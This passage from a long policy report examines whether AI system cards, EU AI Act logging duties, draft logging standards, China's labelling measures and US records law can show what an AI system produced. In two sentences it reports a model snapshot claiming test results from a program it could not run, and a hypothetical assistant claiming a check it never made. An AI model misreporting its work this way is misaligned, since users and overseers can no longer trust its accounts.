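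For ordinary prose, the card does not supply even the first of these numbers. An investigator judging whether a model or a person wrote the leaflet would want to know how likely each was to produce its 300 words, as in Schnell's calculation about ideal detectors. Test scores measure how good or how safe a model's answers are, not how likely it is to produce a particular text. A card can therefore establish what a provider knew and disclosed about a system by a certain date, but it cannot show that the system made a given output.

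### How much context the reports give

A reader can test the four assumptions only if the provider explains how it ran its evaluations. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines how often providers do this. Drawing on 25 earlier papers, it lists nine things that a report on an AI evaluation should cover, including who did the testing, what access they had, and who paid them. It then scores 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, including system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information.

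The reports averaged 0.86. They scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators tested (1.25). They scored lowest on the testers' access and resources (0.35) and on the integrity of the process (0.15), which covers conflicts of interest and how the company chose its testers. Scores varied even within one company. Four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, the highest score in the study.

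None of the 20 reports gave what Staufer and colleagues call obsolescence criteria, the changes after which a report's findings no longer apply. These changes could include further training, a new component or a new setting. The omission matters in disputes about old outputs because, without these criteria, the resident has to guess whether a model update in February made a card from the previous autumn out of date.

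The scores measure how fully a company reports, not how well it tests, so a careful evaluation described in little detail would score badly. The three-point scale is also crude. The reports they cover are older than the current cards, which have improved in at least some places. For example, the Astra card gives the length of Apollo's test and notes that Apollo could read the model's reasoning on two of the three days, the kind of detail Staufer and colleagues usually found missing.

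Official guidance did little to encourage such detail. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies compared, eight asked for or provided disclosure about the integrity of the process, and two did so about the testers' access.

### What the law makes public

California now requires some of this publication. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When a developer releases such a model, or a substantially modified version of one, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, languages, types of output and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.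 Anthropic lists the act among the rules its internal compliance framework addresses.

A developer can update a model without publishing a new report if the model isn't "substantially modified", even if the update changes how the model words its answers or handles spreadsheets. The latest report therefore may not accurately describe the version that produced a particular output.

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Its duties begin in January 2027 under the amendments agreed with the legislature, so it did not apply to the September cards.

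Under the EU AI Act, most of the detail is not public. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to write technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model and keep it up to date.

| Document | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| California: transparency report | The public, though the developer may redact trade secrets and security details |
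| California: reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of risks from a developer's internal use of its models | State authorities |
| EU: technical documentation | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU: information on a model's abilities and limits | Companies that build the model into their own products |
| EU: summary of the training content | The public |

A developer that redacts its Californian report must keep the full text for five years. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models keep old versions of their technical documentation for ten years after the model's release. A regulator could use these records years later to find out what a provider knew about the version in the firm's log. Neither set of rules lets the resident demand the records or requires a provider to keep the conversation in which the model drafted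 section 3.

### When a card becomes evidence

A published system card is a dated statement by a company about its own product, so it is much better evidence about the company than about any output. Suppose that in October 2026 the firm's assistant, now running on Fable 5.1, writes "I checked these levels against the gauge readings", but the log contains no such check. The firm argues that nobody could have expected an AI to invent one. A lawyer could argue that the firm had fair warning, because in September Anthropic had described an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 that reported "in my runs v2 wins decisively" about a program it had no means of running. The lawyer could not use that passage for a report from March, because Anthropic had not yet published it.

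A card can also be evidence against the provider. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, without proving that the companies meant to deceive. A system card's claims about safeguards or testing could fall under this rule if consumers rely on them. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith.

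An error in a card does not by itself prove that a company broke either rule. OpenAI's HealthBench scores were wrong for 19 days and Anthropic's quotation was wrong for one day, and both companies announced the corrections themselves. NTIA observed that when each company chooses its own format, readers find it hard to tell whether the company hid a missing detail or did not know it. To find out, an investigator would need the company's original test results, the version it tested, and a copy of the card from before any correction.

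## What AI laws require logs to show

In the flood-report case, anyone can download the system card, but only the firm or its AI supplier can produce a log, and possibly neither kept one. Whether the law required a log depends mainly on what the AI was for. The EU AI Act's logging rules cover only high-risk systems, such as AI for screening job applicants, scoring credit or grading students. They do not cover an office assistant that drafts a report on flood defences. Most disputes over who wrote an essay, a leaflet or a report therefore fall outside these rules.

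A company can bring an ordinary chatbot under the AI Act's logging rules by changing its purpose. If a retailer sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, Article 25 makes the retailer the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties, including logging. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with this year's changes marked, the chatbot's original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and give access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the chatbot's terms could leave the retailer to set up the logging alone.

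### When the duties begin

In December 2026 the logging duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply to anyone. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It set three dates that matter here:

- **2 December 2026:** generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 must mark their output. Newer systems have had this duty since August.
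- **2 December 2027:** the high-risk rules begin for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring. This is 16 months later than planned, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.
- **2 August 2028:** the high-risk rules begin for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts.

Article 111 of the Act also exempts systems that were already on the market before the high-risk rules began, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by a separate deadline. A private employer could therefore use an old hiring tool to reject an applicant in 2029, even if the tool never had to keep a log.

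The amending regulation did not change the wording of Articles 12, 18, 19, 21 or 26, which contain most of the rules on logs and documents, but it allows exceptions for regulated products. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify which duties it will limit where a product's own safety law gives equal or better protection. These can include the duty to build a log and the provider's duty to keep it, but not the deployer's.

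### From the vendor's design to the employer's files

Suppose a software company starts selling a hiring system in January 2028. On 10 March a retailer uses it to rank 300 applicants and rejects the one ranked 240th.

The vendor's first duty comes from Article 12, under which a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

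1. identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, for example to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification;
2. helping the provider monitor the system after sale;
3. helping the deployer monitor it in use.

A log that serves these purposes may also show what the AI contributed to a decision, but Article 12 does not list that as a purpose.

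Article 12 also requires only that a system be able to log, while the retention rules apply to logs the system has generated. Read literally, these rules would leave a retailer that switched logging off with nothing to keep. Other articles probably close most of this gap. Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. An authority would want to know whether the vendor's instructions told the retailer to leave logging on.

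The vendor must then keep the logs under its control (Article 19), and the retailer must keep those under its own (Article 26(6)). The retention period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial services law requires.

Control of the logs may be hard to establish. Whichever company hosts the hiring system, the vendor or the retailer, probably controls its logs. But the vendor may have built its product on another company's language model, and that company may hold the only copy of the model's replies. Article 25(4) requires the vendor and the model's provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply with the Act. A careful vendor would use that agreement to obtain the logs.

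If both companies keep their logs for exactly six months, the record of the ranking will be deleted on 10 September 2028, before an applicant who complains in November could use it. The authority could argue that six months was too short for a hiring system, since people may take longer than that to discover discrimination, but a successful argument would not recover the deleted log.

Article 18 requires the vendor to keep the technical documentation, the quality-management documents and the declaration that the system complies with the Act for ten years after the system goes on the market, in this case until January 2038. An authority could use these documents to learn how the vendor designed and tested the ranking method but, as with a system card, could not use them to establish that the system put this applicant in 240th place.

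### Monitoring, incidents and access

Article 26(5) requires the retailer to monitor the system according to the vendor's instructions and to pass relevant information to the vendor. If the retailer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must inform the vendor or distributor and the authority, and suspend use. The article does not require the retailer to check every ranking or to record its monitoring in any particular form. A manager could review monthly averages without learning how the system treated a particular applicant.

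Article 72 separately requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including some data from deployers, and to follow a written monitoring plan. The plan is part of the technical documentation, so an authority can later compare what the vendor planned to monitor with the data it collected.

The serious incidents covered by Article 73 include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the hiring system could qualify. The vendor must report an incident once it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread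 infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The vendor then has to investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule resembles a litigation hold, but it expressly covers only changes to the system, not the deletion of logs. If the six-month retention period for a relevant log entry ends during the investigation, the vendor would be wise to keep the entry, because it may be the only evidence of what the system did.

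Under Article 21, an authority that makes a reasoned request can see the vendor's documentation and any logs the vendor controls, and must keep them confidential. Deployers have a more general duty to cooperate with authorities. None of these articles gives the applicant access to the log. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, but the retailer can write that explanation without handing over any log entries.

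### The only list of log fields

Article 12(3) of the Act lists the minimum that a system must be able to log, but only for remote biometric identification. This means recognising people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a station with a police watchlist. The Act has no equivalent list for the hiring system.

| Information | Remote biometric identification | Other high-risk systems |
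|---|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | Required | Not listed |
| Reference database that the system searched | Required | Not listed |
| Input data | Required if the search led to a match | Not listed |
| People who verified the result | Required | Not listed |
| Full output | Not listed | Not listed |
| Version of the system | Not listed | Not listed |

The log must identify the people who verified a result because Article 14(5) bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate. The Act does not expressly require logs to identify who checked a hiring decision. The log need not contain the input for searches that found no match, so if the system failed to recognise a wanted person, the minimum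 log would show when the system was running but not the face it missed.

### Whether Article 12 requires prompts and outputs

Suppose the hiring system also writes a short assessment of each applicant, and the vendor is choosing between two logs. The first records the time, the user's account, the system version and the applicant's rank. The second also stores the CV, anything the manager typed and the full assessment. An investigator could see what the AI wrote only in the second log, so it matters whether the law requires that one.

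The wording of Article 12 suggests that high-risk systems don't have to log all their input. It refers to "events", which the Act does not define, and mentions input data only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include input that led to a match. There would have been little reason to add that requirement if every high-risk log already had to contain all the input. California's police-report law, by contrast, explicitly requires departments to keep the AI's first draft.

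The draft European standard *prEN 18229-1*, from CEN, one of the EU's official standards bodies, also gives the smaller log some support. It explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". An authority or the provider must be able to verify from this account that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A version number and a record of the settings might be enough for the first check.

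The second check is harder if the logs leave out content. If a manager asks the hiring system to guess which applicants are planning to have children, the request is outside the system's intended purpose, but only the prompt would show that. Some risks to fundamental rights are also hard to detect without content. If an assessment marked an applicant down for a career break spent caring for a parent, a list of times and ranks would not include the reason.

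CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a 2025 draft of an international logging standard, falls between the two. It lists inputs and outputs as examples of what a log can contain, but requires only those relevant to detecting events, recorded at a frequency that is technically feasible and lets the provider manage the risk. The risk must also determine which events are logged. A vendor might log every assessment the hiring system makes, because any of them could be discriminatory, but only unusual readings from a system that monitors a machine's temperature.

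Article 12 probably requires a high-risk system to be able to record content when the article's three purposes cannot otherwise be met, but does not require every such system to store all its prompts and outputs. A vendor whose system writes assessments of people would find it hard to justify a log with none of that text. A hash of the text would be a poor substitute, because an investigator could not check it for bias. A shorter retention period or tighter access would protect applicants' privacy with less damage to the evidence.

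No court has tested either reading, since the duty has not begun. Until one does, vendors will probably look to the technical standards.

### Unfinished logging standards

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European Commission has asked European standards bodies to write in support of an EU law. Following one is voluntary. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a finished standard against the Act and, if the standard reflects the law accurately, has its reference published in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the corresponding parts of the Act.

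No logging standard for the AI Act had been published by July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), an official status list from Luxembourg. The list shows a published standard for quality management, EN 18286, but both logging standards were still under development. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical foundation, while the European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act and would provide the presumption of conformity. By June, ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft, and the European standard had just gone out for comment.

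CEN plans to publish the European standard on 30 May 2027 and its edition of the international one on 14 June 2027. If it meets those dates, vendors of hiring systems will have about six months before their duties begin, and the European Commission will need part of that time for its review. Vendors that wait for the final text may have to redesign their logs in a hurry.

The drafts are much more specific than the Act. Under CEN's draft of ISO/IEC 24970, user requests, their outcomes, software errors, suspected attacks and human interventions can trigger a log entry. The draft also gives a user's decision to override the system as an example of an event. In the hiring case, an entry for that event could show that a manager moved an applicant from 240th place to the shortlist. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German engineering association, lists the information an entry should capture,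 including error details, time-stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs.

The vendor's technical documentation would have to justify the choice of events to log and any limits imposed for privacy. It would also have to specify what happens when the log runs out of memory, which is useful because Shaw's crash tests erased a log's newest entries without breaking its hash chain.

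The CEN draft goes further than the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider would have to ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Six months might be far too short for a system whose mistakes take years to appear. But CEN warns that the draft may change without notice.

Neither Article 12 nor Article 19 requires a tamper-evident log. The international draft requires organisations to identify what they need to protect a log's integrity, but its general requirements do not specify a method such as a hash chain. A vendor could therefore keep every entry the Act requires in a file that its administrators can edit. An authority would have good reason to ask for a second record, such as the retailer's copy.

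The process for writing these standards has also drawn criticism. Under a decision described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), an AI standard can skip its final vote if the earlier consultation goes well. Comments from that consultation then have to wait for the next version. CEN and CENELEC call this exceptional and temporary, and say the consultation remains open to all national members and stakeholders. If they use the shortcut for a logging standard, its first version could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness in this process. The concern is reasonable because the committees that write the standards may in practice decide whether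 a log contains the AI's words.

### Showing that an editor reviewed an AI text

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes and some published text, whether they used an ordinary chatbot or a high-risk system. For a deepfake, the main evidence of compliance is the published copy with its label. Compliance is harder to prove when a deployer leaves a text unlabelled under the exception for human review and editorial responsibility.

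Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, deployers that rely on this exception should document who holds editorial responsibility and how their review process works, but they need not record each review. Suppose the engineering firm published a new flood report today without a label. The firm might record in its file that the head of hydrology holds editorial responsibility and that a qualified engineer checks every figure before publication. An authority could see from this that the firm had a suitable procedure, but not whether anyone followed it for section 3.

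If someone had an AI rewrite the conclusions after the engineer's check, the exception would no longer apply, and the file would be even less useful. A general description of the process gives no times, so the firm would need both the version the engineer approved and the version it published.

There is a case for the lighter rule, because a newsroom may publish hundreds of items a day and a detailed file on each could expose confidential sources or discussions between editors. However, a deployer can record the reviewer's name, the date and the approved version without keeping those discussions. Any organisation that expects complaints would be sensible to do so, even though the code does not require it.

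### Penalties

Under Article 99, a provider that fails to build or keep the required logs, or to keep its technical documentation, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a deployer that breaches Article 26 or fails to label content under Article 50. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so a vendor with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000.

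The maximum fine for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request is lower, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For the larger company, that is €20 million. A company that deleted its logs too early therefore risks a second fine if it misleads the authority about what they contained. Each member state decides whether and how much its public bodies, such as town councils, can be fined.

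### China's labels and logs

China's labelling measures of September 2025 apply based on what a service outputs, so they cover ordinary text, image, audio and video services that would have no logging duty under the EU Act, where that duty depends on the risk of the use. Under Article 5 of the measures, the hidden label must state that AI generated the content and give the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The EU code only encourages providers to include the company's name.

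Online platforms have to check uploads for these labels. Article 6 sets out three levels of certainty:

- If the platform finds a hidden label, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated.
- If it finds none but the user declares that AI was involved, it must tell them that the content may be AI-generated.
- If it has neither but detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it must describe the content as suspected AI material.

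The platform also adds its name or code and a reference number to the file's metadata, which provides some record of where the file has been if the metadata is kept. The three levels give viewers a better idea of the evidence than a single "AI" label would, but a platform's detector can still be wrong about the third group.

The measures require logs only for content that a user requested without a visible label, and these logs must include information about who received it. China's Cybersecurity Law separately requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months.

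Suppose a service covered by these measures had made the leaflet's flood picture without a visible label. An investigator could read the provider's name and the reference number in the metadata, then ask the provider which user received the picture. That could lead to a person much faster than a European watermark, which may identify only the company. This approach would fail if someone had stripped the metadata, and it might fail even with the metadata intact, because the measures do not expressly require the log to include the reference number. The same rule makes it harder to publish a satirical picture anonymously, which is a considerable drawback.

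### Questions an authority may ask

| Question | Record that answers it | Legal source |
|---|---|---|
| What did this high-risk system do, and when? | Automatic log, kept for at least six months | EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26(6) |
| Did AI write this particular passage? | Stored output, if the log includes it | No express EU duty; Article 12 may require it for some high-risk systems |
| Who confirmed this face match? | Log entry identifying the people who verified it | Articles 12(3) and 14(5) |
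| How did the provider design and test the system? | Technical documentation, kept for ten years | Articles 11 and 18 |
| Did the deployer follow the instructions and monitor the system? | Instructions for use, and any monitoring notes or notices to the provider | Articles 13 and 26 |
| Did the provider watch the system's performance after sale? | Monitoring plan and the data collected | Article 72 |
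| When did the provider learn of a serious incident, and what did it do? | Incident report and investigation file | Article 73 |
| Why does this AI text have no label? | Name of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and a description of the review process | Article 50(4) and the voluntary code |
| Which service made this file? (China) | Hidden label in the metadata | Labelling measures, Article 5 |
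| Who received this content without a visible label? (China) | Provider's log, kept for at least six months | Labelling measures, Article 9 |

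## When ordinary record-keeping rules cover prompts, drafts and logs

Government agencies and securities firms had to keep records long before chatbots existed, and most of the rules don't mention AI. The US Federal Records Act, for example, dates from 1950, according to House Oversight Democrats (2026). If an agency employee has a chatbot draft a letter, the Act has no special rule for the prompt or the draft, so the agency must keep them only if they count as "records".

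In law, "record" usually means only information that an organisation has a duty to keep, and the exact definition varies from law to law. If a saved chat falls outside the definition, its owner can be free to delete it, even when it is excellent evidence of AI involvement.

### What makes a chat a federal record

Under the Federal Records Act, information in any format must meet two conditions to be a federal record. First, an agency must have made or received it under federal law or in connection with public business. Second, the agency must have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation", as evidence of the agency's activities or because of the information it contains. A prompt that an employee types as part of their job meets the first condition, so most doubts about AI chats concern the second.

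The US National Archives, which oversees record-keeping across the federal government, explained how to apply this definition in the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), a memo dated 21 August. Using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. What happens to the material afterwards matters more, and the National Archives tells agencies to consider whether they:

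- used it in the course of official business;
- relied on it in making a decision;
- circulated it to other people;
- integrated it into their own systems;
- had control over it;
- must keep it for some other business or legal reason.

The memo doesn't assign weights to these factors, and each agency is mainly responsible for deciding. The memo gives examples of material the rules cover and material they don't.

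| Material | Likely a federal record | Likely not a federal record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Saved in an agency system, and either circulated or used for official purposes | Preliminary questions that the employee never shares or uses |
| Outputs | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Research results that nobody acts on |
| Meeting notes | An AI summary that staff circulate or treat as the official account | Notes that only help the user remember |
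| Audit trails | Captured and used for official business, such as an investigation | Kept only for the employee's convenience |
| Software | Models or code written by or for the agency | Commercial products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, unless the agency significantly modifies them |
| Training data | Copies of agency records used to train AI | Purchased data that the agency must return to the vendor |

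The National Archives excludes only commercial AI software itself from federal records, so an agency need not archive a copy of ChatGPT. If an employee saves a ChatGPT answer in an agency system and uses it for official business, that answer is probably a record. GovExec's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) describes the exclusion too broadly when it reports that uses of programs such as Gemini and ChatGPT are probably not federal records.

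Some prompts are worth keeping even when the AI's answers are not. Agency staff may use AI to search for documents that members of the public request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The National Archives suggests that an agency might require those staff to save their search prompts in each case file. If a requester complains that the search missed something, the agency can show what it asked the AI to find.

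### Audit trails that users can switch on and off

Some AI products let individual users choose whether to keep a history of their prompts and results. In one of the National Archives' scenarios, an employee switches this feature on while exploring topics for a white paper. She then changes the focus of the paper and never uses the answers, shares them or saves them in an agency system. The history is probably a personal file, which she can delete without an approved retention schedule.

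An agency may also log everything its employees do on its AI platform. The National Archives says that merely keeping such a log does not make it a federal record. In a second scenario, the security department suspects an employee of misusing resources and captures the log of that person's AI use for an investigation. The captured log is a federal record and, under that agency's filing rules, belongs in the case file.

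A log entry can thus become a record without any change to its text. Suppose an agency deletes its AI log after 30 days, and on day 40 an applicant asks whether AI wrote their rejection letter. If an investigator copied the relevant entry on day 20, the agency should still have it. If nobody did, the entry is gone, and the agency can argue that it was never a record, even though it would have been equally good evidence.

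### Records that agencies may soon destroy

An agency may destroy a federal record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Two of these schedules allow very short retention periods, and both can apply to AI material. A *transitory* record is one the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for financial or legal obligations. The agency can destroy it as soon as it is no longer useful. An *intermediary* record is one staff use to create a later record, and the agency can destroy it once the later record exists.

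Suppose an analyst at a federal agency has an AI draft a report on flood defences, shares the draft with colleagues and edits it for publication. The draft is probably an intermediary record, so the agency may delete it on the day the final version is complete. If the analyst had kept the draft private, it might not have been a record. California's police departments, in contrast, must keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the official report.

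The final report has its own retention period, which depends on the type of document. The National Archives says, "The fact that AI was used is secondary." That is a sensible way to decide how long a report will be useful, but it lets an agency follow the rules perfectly and still have no evidence of who or what drafted the report.

### A prompt on a vendor's server

The guidance is hardest to apply when a chat influences a decision but nobody saves the chat. Suppose an official uses ChatGPT to compare three grant applications and asks which one to reject. The official follows the answer and writes a one-page decision that does not mention AI. The only copy of the chat is on OpenAI's servers.

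The National Archives says that an agency has not necessarily "received" AI-created information just because a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively retains it. The agency does receive it if someone downloads it, or otherwise captures it in an agency system, and uses it for official purposes. On this reading, the answer about the grants may not be a record.

There are good arguments that the chat is a record. The official wrote the prompt as part of their job and relied on the answer in a decision. The National Archives' examples of non-records are mostly things that nobody used, but the official used this chat. Material can also be appropriate for preservation even if no agency policy covers it. Agencies must document their substantive decisions, including those officials make orally, so it would be strange if a chat that settled a grant application needed less documentation than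 a phone call.

However, the official could document the decision without keeping the chat. A note that "ChatGPT ranked this application last and I agreed" would disclose the AI's involvement, but not what the official had told ChatGPT about the applicants or whether the answer misdescribed one of them. An unsuccessful applicant would need to see the chat to find that out.

Even if the chat is a record, the agency may have trouble finding it. In EPIC's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* (2024), Enid Zhou, a lawyer at that digital-rights group, pointed out that a reference to OpenAI's own data storage in a clause of its contract with the Department of Homeland Security could raise doubts about whether an agency can search those records to answer a FOIA request.

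Agencies had already faced a similar problem with messaging apps. The National Archives' *Recordkeeping Requirements for Records Created on Third-Party Messaging Applications* (2025) says agencies can use automated tools to capture every message on services such as Signal and WhatsApp, then sort the messages by category or have users decide about each one. An agency that did the same with AI chats would have a copy of the grant official's conversation even if the official never thought to save it.

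### Whether agencies can avoid oversight by saving nothing

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) criticise this approach in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, arguing that agencies effectively insulate their decisions from oversight if they fail to create records of their AI interactions. The guidance is open to this objection because, in several of its examples, saving a prompt in an agency system makes it more likely to count as a record. An official who expects criticism therefore has a reason not to save it. Officials with nothing to hide may also lose important chats because they don't realise the chats have become part of a decision.

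The best defence of the guidance is the volume of material. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reports that more than 3.4 million people across the federal government were using AI in May. If each sent ten prompts a day, agencies would accumulate more than 34 million daily, many of them requests to shorten an email or fix a spreadsheet formula. Storing them all would create a large collection of sensitive information, and staff who disliked the surveillance might switch to private accounts that their agency cannot log. Federal law also lets officials throw away rough notes that they never circulate or rely on, and there is no obvious reason to treat an unused chatbot answer more strictly.

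This defence works well for the abandoned white-paper research but poorly for the grant decision. Rough notes record an official's own thinking, which a court or congressional committee can ask the official about. But a chatbot may have supplied facts or reasons that the official cannot reconstruct from memory. Agencies could meet most of the criticism by capturing chats whenever the output shapes a decision or enters an official document, which would be far less burdensome than keeping everything. The National Archives comes close to this by listing reliance as a factor, but it does not say that reliance alone is enough to require keeping a chat.

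### Broader rules in states and counties

Some local governments look first at what a chat is about. In King County, Washington, prompts and outputs are public records if the use relates to county business. The abandoned white-paper research would probably qualify there. The retention period depends on each record's content and function, and could be short.

North Carolina's retention requirements also cover prompts, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*. Officials generally may not destroy public records unless a retention schedule allows it. JD Supra's *Navigating the Digital Tide*, which advises ports in Washington State, warns that records could be unlawfully destroyed and recommends designated accounts that save chats. These accounts would also help with searches, since a records officer may be unable to search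 chats in employees' individual accounts.

An agency that must keep a chat does not necessarily have to release it to the public. WPSU (2026) reports that Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro's office refused requests for AI chats, arguing that they were personal working papers and internal deliberations. The state's Office of Open Records largely agreed. Melissa Melewsky, a lawyer for the state's news publishers, said that such chats are still presumptively public, so an agency has to prove that an exemption applies. Similar disputes may follow in California, where someone has asked a city for its "generative AI records" (Choi, 2026).

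### The president's conversations with Grok

The White House comes under a different law, the Presidential Records Act. On 28 October 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, two senior Democrats in the House of Representatives, wrote to President Trump that any prompts he and White House staff submit to chatbots as part of their official duties belong to the United States, as do the answers, and that the White House must preserve them (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). They name Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity.

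The letter followed a report in TIME about an Oval Office meeting in December 2025 between Trump and Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) says that, according to an official who was there, Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. Trump reportedly also asked how Venezuelans would react if US forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would welcome it. US forces seized Maduro a few weeks later.

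The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) points out that no evidence has emerged that Grok determined the operation. A saved chat would show what Trump asked, what Grok answered and when. It could not show whether Trump had already made up his mind, so investigators would also need meeting notes and military planning documents from before the chat.

The two Democrats have a strong argument that the Act's definition covers the question about Maduro. That definition includes material that the president creates or receives during activities that "relate to or have an effect upon" official duties. The passage they quote lacks the Federal Records Act's further condition that the material be preserved or appropriate for preservation, so a chat might qualify as a record more easily in the White House than at an agency. The definition less clearly covers questions about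 Trump's legacy, because some of them may have been personal.

Whether the Act still binds the White House is also in dispute. In April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Act is unconstitutional, according to the House Democrats' Litigation Task Force, which supports a lawsuit by historians who want to protect the records. KTVZ reports that the White House counsel told staff that the administration no longer considers itself bound by the Act. The counsel still told them to preserve material related to their duties, but not text messages about gossip or "workplace minutiae". In response to the Democrats' letter, a White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all records required by law, which is not very reassuring if the administration believes that the main law on the subject is invalid.

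Raskin and Garcia asked for a briefing by 11 November, but as members of the minority they could not compel one. Democrats won the House that month and take control in January 2027. Cortellessa reports that the two would then be in line to chair the Judiciary and Oversight committees. Those committees can issue subpoenas, but they could obtain only the chats that somebody has kept.

### What securities firms must keep

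The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees brokers, set most of the record-keeping rules for American securities firms. As of August 2026 neither had retention rules specifically for AI, according to the panel of lawyers, compliance executives and technology vendors in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). The panel said that existing rules on communications, supervision and record-keeping generally apply whether a person or an AI did the work. One of these, the SEC's Rule 17a-4, says brokers must keep communications relating to their "business as such" for at least three years.

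FINRA has published guidance on AI without creating a new retention period. Regulatory Notice 24-09 covers, among other things, firms that use generative AI to supervise staff, for example by reviewing their emails. PYMNTS reports that such firms should address the model's reliability, the integrity of their data and how they govern the technology. FINRA's 2026 oversight report made generative AI a separate topic and suggests that firms monitor prompts and outputs, which can include storing logs of both and tracking which version of a model they used and when. An investigator would want these details, but the report presents such monitoring as good practice, so a firm without the logs has not necessarily broken a rule.

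Lawyers who advise these firms find some cases much clearer than others. Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) agree in *AI compliance*, a podcast from the law firm Reed Smith, that a firm should keep its chatbot's conversations with customers, because FINRA treats them as communications with the public. Craparo adds that an output may be a record if it is evidence of a compliance process, such as a check of staff emails. A draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere may not be a record.

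Internal chats are the most difficult to classify. When an employee asks an AI assistant about a bond, the exchange could be a business communication, or it could be more like a web search. The difference matters because, as Craparo explains, firms must keep many communications that are not final but usually keep only the final version of other records. Diana says that some firms retain their Copilot data for longer, outside the formal archive, in case regulators later ask for it. That seems sensible, since a firm cannot recreate a chat it has deleted.

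PYMNTS reports that regulators have begun AI enforcement under existing rules, but the best-known record-keeping cases concern messaging apps. In December 2021 the SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $125 million for failing to keep messages about its business that employees had sent on personal devices, including through WhatsApp. The case involved messages between people, not AI, but it shows that the record-keeping rule still applies when employees use an outside service. That would matter if regulators decided that internal AI chats are communications too.

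### The same chat under two tests

The federal test depends on how an agency used the material, while the securities rules depend heavily on whether it is a business communication, so they can lead to different results for similar chats.

| What happened | Federal agency | Securities firm |
|---|---|---|
| An employee asks a research question and ignores the answer | Likely not a record | Unsettled; it resembles a web search |
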